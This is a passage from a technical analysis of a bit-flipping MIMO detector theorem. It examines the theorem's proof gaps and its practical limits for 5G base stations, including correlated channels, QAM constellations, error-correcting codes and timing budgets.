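A proof of this prediction would settle the window for ML detection, but a plain union bound isn't enough. At ρ = 2 log N − log log N + s, the expected number of better words with one wrong bit is about 0.28e^(−s/2), which is small when s is large. The expected number with two wrong bits is about 0.1√(log N) e^(−s), which grows with N for any fixed s.

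That second average is misleading because it comes mostly from rare draws in which the noise lines up very strongly with one column. Flipping that column's bit then improves the fit by more than flipping any one of many other bits worsens it. In those draws the one-bit neighbour already fits better than the transmitted word, so the pairs add almost nothing to the chance of failure. A proof would have to set such draws aside before counting pairs and larger sets, and allow for the small overlaps between columns.

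The fast detector requires a further proof, because its search can get stuck elsewhere even if the transmitted word has the lowest objective value. The present proof rules this out with a union bound over the same error sets, so the same difficulty would arise.

### How large N has to be

The proof repeatedly assumes that N is "sufficiently large". Papailiopoulos doesn't work out the sizes, but putting numbers into his inequalities gives them:

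| Step of the proof | What has to hold | Smallest N |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 leaves few errors | 2/(log N)^(1/4) < 1 | 8.9 million |
| The controlled ball excludes some words | 4/(log N)^(1/4) < 1 | a number with 112 digits |
| Noise bound in the outer region | 1 + 3 log log N < (log N)/80 | about 820 digits |
| Noise bound in the inner region | 9/(log N)^(1/4) ≤ log 2 | about 12,300 digits |
| Length bound in the inner region | union bound below 1 | about 33,600 digits |
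| Length bound in the whole ball | union bound below 1 | about 118 trillion digits |

The last row comes from Lemma 7.1, the rough length bound, which fails for one error set with probability at most 2e^(−N/128). Write u for (log N)^(1/4), so that the ball contains words with up to 4N/u wrong bits. The logarithm of the number of error sets is then about (4N/u)(1 + log(u/4)), and the union bound is useful only if

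$$\frac{4}{u}\left(1+\log\frac{u}{4}\right)<\frac{1}{128}.$$

This first holds at u ≈ 4,056, or log N ≈ 2.7 × 10¹⁴. By then the stage 1 bound has fallen to 0.05 per cent. So the term that shrinks most slowly in the limit isn't the one that determines how large N must be for the proof to apply.

Only the first of these sizes is anywhere near an ordinary N, and a bound just below 1 gives almost no information. The stage 1 bound falls to 10 per cent only when log N reaches 160,000, which gives N more than 69,000 digits. The written proof therefore gives no useful guarantee about the failure probability of any system anyone could build.

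These sizes reflect choices that kept the proof readable. Papailiopoulos calls the exponent 1/4 "deliberately loose" and says that the same argument would allow a ball only slightly wider than N/√(log N). Because the condition is on a fourth root of a logarithm, small changes to the bounds greatly change the N required. One could replace the tail bound in Lemma 7.1 with the exact rate for a sum of squared Gaussians, and the stage 1 bound with the large-system estimate of its error rate. If the ball is still four times as wide as the starting distance, that step would then begin to work when N has about 29 digits, instead of 118 trillion digits. The other steps would need similar care, and the estimate for stage 1 would need a proof at growing SNR.

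Experience with the box relaxation also suggests that the detector works at much smaller sizes than its proof guarantees. For that method, Hu and Lu bounded the distance between the distribution of the number of wrong bits and a Poisson distribution by a power of log N divided by N^(1/5). At N = 200, N^(1/5) is 2.9, so the bound is too weak to be useful. Yet the two distributions agreed closely in 10,000 simulated trials at that size. Hu and Lu had not tried to optimise the bound's rate of decay.

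### The missing simulations

Papailiopoulos reports no simulations. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of this detector near 2 log N, or a theorem that narrows the window or improves the constants. The 2008 simulations of nearly the same detector did not test exact recovery.

A test on 10,000 blocks at N = 1,000 would take an ordinary computer well under an hour, since each block needs about 1.3 × 10⁹ operations. At ρ = 13.8, the one-bit calculation predicts that ML detection fails on about one block in ten, which is often enough to measure a difference between the detectors.

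Nobody can run ML detection by exhaustive search at that size, but a simulation can still separate the two kinds of failure because the transmitted word is known. If the detector returns a wrong word that fits the received signal better than the transmitted one, ML detection would have failed too. If the wrong word fits worse, the search got stuck at a false stopping point. The share of blocks in the second group would show how often the search causes the failure at realistic sizes. Repeating the test at several values of N would show whether that share shrinks as N grows. The asymptotic theorem predicts that it does, but doesn't give the N at which it becomes small.

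### Exact arithmetic

The cost of O(N³) counts steps on an idealised computer with exact arithmetic, and Papailiopoulos makes no claim about the number of bit operations.

In general, the two ways of counting can differ enormously. Starting from 3 and squaring 100 times in a row takes 100 steps on the idealised computer, but the answer has about 6 × 10²⁹ digits, too many for any real computer to write down. So a polynomial number of exact steps doesn't by itself imply a polynomial running time on real hardware.

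The detector only solves one linear system, which the added N/ρ keeps well conditioned, and then repeatedly adds columns to a running vector. The proof also leaves room for rounding errors. It allows stage 1 to get many bits wrong, so small errors in the estimate b hardly matter. In stage 2, at the threshold SNR, every wrong word in the ball has a flip that lowers the cost by at least 8/(log N)^(1/4), and every flip away from the transmitted word raises it by at least 24/(log N)^(1/4). If rounding shifts the computed changes in cost by much less than these amounts, the search still makes good progress and stops at the transmitted word.

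Numbers whose length grows like log N should therefore be precise enough, and using them would multiply the amount of computation only by some power of log N. A proof would have to bound the rounding errors in the linear solve and their build-up over as many as 4N⌈log₂ N⌉ updates of the running vector, and allow for rounding H and y before the computation starts. This looks like routine work, but without it the theorem doesn't establish how many bits of precision a receiver needs.

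## What the result means for mobile networks

Base stations already use detection methods very close to stage 1 of the new detector. Singh and Jamieson (2025), in *MMGaP*, note that practical 5G deployments still use zero-forcing and MMSE detection. Grimaldi, Duffee and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Inspired Probabilistic Computing for Extremely Large-Scale MIMO Detection*, call MMSE the industry standard and say its short computation time suits 4G and 5G. A base station would only have to add the bit flips. In the theorem's idealised link, the flips extend exact recovery down to the ML threshold with little extra computation. Mobile links differ from that model in several ways, some of which leave the flips with little to correct.

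### Spare antennas

The model has exactly as many measurements as bits, but base stations usually have far more antennas than data streams. Grimaldi and colleagues say 5G arrays have 64 to 128 antennas and expect 256 or more in 6G. LuMaMi, a research testbed, has 100 antennas and serves up to 12 users at once.

To separate one stream from the others, zero-forcing discards the part of its signal that overlaps with theirs. On a channel with independent Gaussian entries, n_r receiving antennas and n_t streams, it keeps on average a fraction (n_r − n_t + 1)/n_r of each stream's energy:

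| Receiving antennas | Streams | Energy kept | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 89% | 0.5 dB |
| 16 | 4 | 81% | 0.9 dB |
| 4 | 4 | 25% | 6 dB |
| 16 | 16 | 6% | 12 dB |

LMMSE does somewhat better than this, especially at low SNR. With 16 antennas and four streams, even a perfect detector has only about a decibel left to gain.

The numerator n_r − n_t + 1 is also the *diversity order* that TU Berlin's *MIMO Receivers* gives for both linear detectors. At high SNR, the error rate is inversely proportional to the SNR raised to that power. For ML detection, the diversity order is n_r. With eight receive antennas and eight streams, a linear detector needs 10 decibels more SNR for each tenfold cut in the error rate, while ML detection needs 1.25 decibels more.

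So the flips are most useful when a base station serves about as many streams as it has antennas. Operators mostly avoid this today, and Singh and Jamieson argue that avoiding it wastes capacity, because a base station could ideally serve one user per antenna. Vijayan says a base station with four antennas operating below 3 GHz may already have to serve four users at once to meet demand.

### Correlated and estimated channels

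The proof requires the columns of H to be independent. On a street, two users' signals may reach the base station along nearly the same path, which makes their columns nearly parallel. Vijayan describes an extreme case, the *keyhole* channel, in which signals from separate users all pass through one narrow gap between buildings.

Correlation of this kind can make the search stop at a wrong answer. Suppose two columns have squared length N and overlap rN, and the two true bits have opposite signs. If both bits are wrong, their effects on the received signal partly cancel, and without noise the squared error is 8ρ(1 − r). Correcting only one of them leaves a squared error of 4ρ. When r is above 1/2, correcting either bit alone raises the error, so the search stops with both wrong. At r = 0.9 the squared error is 0.8ρ, so even ML detection would need five times the SNR to reject this word as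 reliably as it rejects a single wrong bit on an independent channel. A search that also tested flipping pairs of bits could correct both, but ML detection would still need the extra SNR.

The theorem also assumes that the receiver knows H exactly. If the receiver estimates H from pilots, the estimation error acts as extra noise. When the estimate of each entry has a relative error variance ε, the effective SNR is roughly ρ/(1 + ρε). At N = 10,000, an ε of 1 per cent raises the SNR needed for exact recovery by about 0.9 decibels. If ε stays above about 5 per cent, no amount of transmit power is enough for exact recovery.

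Stronger pilots reduce the error in the channel estimate, but the estimate goes out of date as users move. In *EqDeepRx*, Honkala, Korpi and colleagues (2026) simulated users travelling at 30 to 35 metres per second. A conventional LMMSE receiver needed pilots in two of the 14 symbol periods in each slot to reach a block error rate of 10 per cent.

Their simulations also include transmissions from a neighbouring cell, which the model leaves out. This interference reaches all the antennas together, so it is correlated across measurements. The receiver can estimate the correlation and account for it in the LMMSE formula. When Honkala and colleagues removed that step from their receiver, it needed about 5 decibels more.

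### Symbols that carry several bits

Radio signals have two components, which engineers write as the real and imaginary parts of a complex number. In QPSK, also called 4-QAM, each component carries one bit. A link with n antennas at each end then has N = 2n bits and 2n real measurements, as in the theorem, but its real channel matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}\operatorname{Re}H & -\operatorname{Im}H\\ \operatorname{Im}H & \operatorname{Re}H\end{pmatrix}.$$

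Every random number appears twice, apart from signs, so the entries aren't independent and the theorem doesn't apply as stated.

Extending the result to QPSK looks feasible. For any one error set S, the vector h_S consists of 2n independent Gaussians with variance k, as in the original model. The union bounds for stage 2 use only the probabilities for one set at a time, so they would still hold. In stage 1, however, the proof would have to remove rows in pairs.

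Larger constellations are harder. In 16-QAM, each component is −3, −1, 1 or 3. Grimaldi and colleagues describe the usual way to write such a value in bits, which here is 2s₁ + s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are each ±1. The column for s₁ is then exactly twice the column for s₂, so the columns are not independent. Gülbahar (2026), in *M-QAM MIMO Maximum-Likelihood Detection with QAOA*, similarly finds that for quantum detectors, a theory that assumes independent couplings between bits fits QPSK but not larger constellations.

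A search that flips one bit at a time can fail here even without noise. Suppose the transmitter sent +1 and the current guess is −1, with every other symbol correct. Flipping s₁ gives +3, which is as far from +1 as −1 is, and flipping s₂ gives −3, which is further away. Neither flip lowers the cost, so the search stops with the symbol still wrong. Changing a whole symbol at a time avoids this. Grimaldi and colleagues made a similar change to a randomised search. With bits, its error rate stopped improving above a certain SNR. Using variables that take the constellation's values directly lowered this error floor.

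Larger constellations also need more power. In 16-QAM, each real symbol is −3, −1, 1 or 3, and the squares of these values average 5. At the same power, neighbouring values are therefore closer than in the binary case by a factor of √5. The one-neighbour calculation then puts the ML threshold near 10 log N instead of 2 log N, where N now counts real symbols. The same calculation gives 42 log N for 64-QAM and 170 log N for 256-QAM. Whether LMMSE followed by symbol changes would reach these thresholds is an open question.

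### Error correction

The theorem concerns uncoded bits, but mobile networks always protect their data with an error-correcting code, which in 5G is a low-density parity-check (LDPC) code. The transmitter adds redundant bits that satisfy known equations, and the decoder uses those equations to correct errors. If decoding fails, the network sends the block again. Honkala and colleagues judge receivers by the SNR at which 10 per cent of coded blocks fail. That failure rate is a typical target and much looser than exact recovery of the raw bits.

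An error-correcting code's rate is the share of transmitted bits that carry data, and the study's 5G settings use rates from 0.46 to 0.85. By Shannon's formula, an ideal long code of rate 0.85 can correct independent errors in about 2 per cent of the bits, and one of rate 0.46 in about 12 per cent. At N = 10,000 and the threshold SNR, LMMSE alone leaves an estimated 2.5 per cent of bits wrong. An ideal code could correct all these errors with 17 per cent redundancy, without any bit flips.

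Better detection would still be useful, since fewer raw errors allow a higher code rate and so more data. But the relevant measure is throughput after decoding, which the theorem doesn't predict.

The theorem also doesn't help a phone with a weak signal, because no search can recover every uncoded bit below the threshold. Coded links can still work there, and Papailiopoulos notes that they need only a constant SNR. A search may also gain little on a poor link. Singh and Jamieson's detector, which also starts from MMSE and searches for a word with a lower objective value, performed about the same as MMSE near 0 decibels with eight antennas and eight users. With 32 of each, it did worse than MMSE at very low SNR, and Singh and Jamieson suggest that a base station should switch back to MMSE there.

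LDPC decoders also work best with a measure of how reliable each bit is. The usual measure is the *log-likelihood ratio*, the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities of the bit's two possible values. LMMSE supplies this easily, because the size of each estimate shows how certain its sign is, but the new detector returns only signs.

The detector's final gains could fill the gap. The likelihood of a word is proportional to e^(−f/2), where f is its cost, so the log-likelihood ratio between a word and the same word with one bit flipped is half the rise in cost from the flip. In the earlier two-bit example, flipping bit 1 of the final word raises the cost by 1.20, which gives a log-likelihood ratio of 0.6, or odds of about 1.8 to 1 that the bit is right.

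This estimate ignores every rival word that differs in more than one bit, so it tends to be overconfident. Vijayan's detector has the same weakness because its short list may omit the closest rival. He proposes scaling down the values for bits whose best rival ranks low on the list. A similar correction might work for bit flipping, but someone would have to test it with a real decoder.

### Detectors for small systems

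For up to about eight streams, several methods already come close to ML detection. Vijayan's picks one stream, tries every value it could have, and for each value fills in the other streams one after another by cancelling interference and rounding. It repeats this with each stream in turn as the starting point and keeps the word with the lowest cost. He simulated independent channels without coding:

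| Antennas at each end | Constellation | Words on the list | All possible words | Loss compared with ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 256-QAM | 768 | 16.8 million | None visible |
| 4 | 64-QAM | 256 | 16.8 million | None visible |
| 8 | QPSK | 32 | 65,536 | Less than 0.2 dB |

Vijayan co-invented the method, and its US patent dates from 2011. Lwin and Salleh (2025) also report near-ML performance from a tree search on systems with four and eight antennas at each end and up to 64-QAM. *Probabilistic Shaping in MIMO* (Ivanov, Yang and Jiang, 2025), by researchers at the chip maker Qualcomm, uses a nearly optimal detector based on sphere decoding.

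*ETSI ISG MAT* (2026) reports that 5G specifications also include performance requirements for phone receivers that use simplified ML detection to suppress signals meant for other users. The network first tells the phone which constellations those signals use. In the paper's simulations, sending to several users at once clearly outperformed giving each user separate resources only when the phones had such receivers.

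At these sizes, a new detector could gain at most a fraction of a decibel over existing ones, and the asymptotic theorem doesn't guarantee even that gain.

### Larger systems and learned receivers

Bit flipping has more to offer with dozens or hundreds of streams, where lists like Vijayan's have no guarantee, but it also has competition there. Grimaldi and colleagues tested a form of Gibbs sampling that runs 64 copies of the search in parallel and gradually lowers the temperature. With one bit per antenna and 32 antennas at each end, it matched sphere decoding. With 2,048 antennas at each end, it made no errors in 8.6 million bits, or 4,200 whole words, once the ratio of bit energy to noise exceeded 10 decibels. This is good evidence that fast detectors can achieve exact recovery at finite sizes, although the test used independent channels and no proof covers the method.

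Learned receivers mostly address other problems. Honkala and colleagues at Nokia Bell Labs built one that keeps LMMSE and adds small neural networks to clean up the channel estimate before it and refine the symbols after it. With 16 antennas and up to four streams, it needed about 2 decibels less than the conventional receiver to reach 10 per cent block errors, and over 4 decibels less on the type of channel it was trained on. In one test, about half of the 2 decibels came from the better channel estimate alone. A better search for the ML word could not have produced that half, because it would have used the same faulty estimate. *Data-Driven Deep MIMO Detection* (Yi, Yi and colleagues, 2026) also studies networks that learn to cancel interference when the channel estimate is wrong.

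Neural receivers have also run over the air. *Design and Over-the-Air Evaluation of a Digital Twin-Driven Site-Specific Neural Receiver* (2026) compares two of them with LMMSE at five positions in an indoor corridor. The test link had one antenna at each end, so the receivers did not have to separate streams.

### The time available

A 5G slot lasts 1 millisecond or less. In Singh and Jamieson's setup, with 100 MHz of bandwidth, it lasts half a millisecond and contains 36,036 detection problems, or 72 million a second. Their detector needs about 30 Nvidia A100 GPUs to keep up with eight users. They price the 30 GPUs at $225,000 and estimate that the GPUs would add about 20 per cent to the cost of a cell site. Each user gets roughly 50 megabits per second more than with MMSE over most of the SNR range, assuming a perfect channel estimate.

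Neural receivers face the same limit. *Sionna Research Kit* (2025) shows that the time allowed determines how deep the network can be, and therefore the SNR it needs. In *When Does a Neural Receiver Help?* (2026), one pass through a neural receiver took 24 milliseconds on a workstation GPU. Even the chain with MMSE detection took about 13 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, so these times reflect the research software as much as the methods.

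LMMSE with bit flips should need much less computation than Singh and Jamieson's search. For eight QPSK users (N = 16), Stage 1 takes about 6,500 operations per detection problem, and a search with a few flips adds around 10 per cent. For the whole 100 MHz, the total is about 5 × 10¹¹ operations a second, less than 3 per cent of one A100's peak rate. Real hardware runs well below its peak, and this count leaves out channel estimation and decoding, but the gap is still large.

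The search becomes a bigger share of the work when the channel barely changes from one detection problem to the next, because the receiver can reuse its matrix calculations and both stages then take on the order of N² operations. The theorem's cap also allows up to 256 flips at N = 16, which would take about three times as long as stage 1. A receiver with a deadline would set a much lower cap, and the guarantee as written would no longer apply.

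### What a trial would have to show

In a base station, bit flipping would run between the linear detector and the LDPC decoder. Singh and Jamieson put their own search at this point in Nvidia's 5G software, so the same setup could test bit flipping. A sensible first trial would use QPSK, 16 to 64 antennas and an equal number of users, with the channel estimated from pilots. It would measure the SNR at which 10 per cent of coded blocks fail, the throughput, and the longest time any slot takes.

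Bit flipping would have to beat plain MMSE and also match MMSE with successive interference cancellation, which decides the streams one at a time, or come close to it in less time. Cancellation outperformed Singh and Jamieson's basic search at high SNR with 16 users. With 32 users, it missed the 5G deadline in their tests, so a detector that needs less computation could still be useful there. The trial would then need to include larger constellations and correlated channels, where the search would have to change whole symbols and perhaps pairs of them.

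As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have run such a trial or extended the theorem to QAM or correlated channels. The closest evidence is the 2008 simulations of likelihood-ascent search, which included QPSK and, in a separate test, an error-correcting code.
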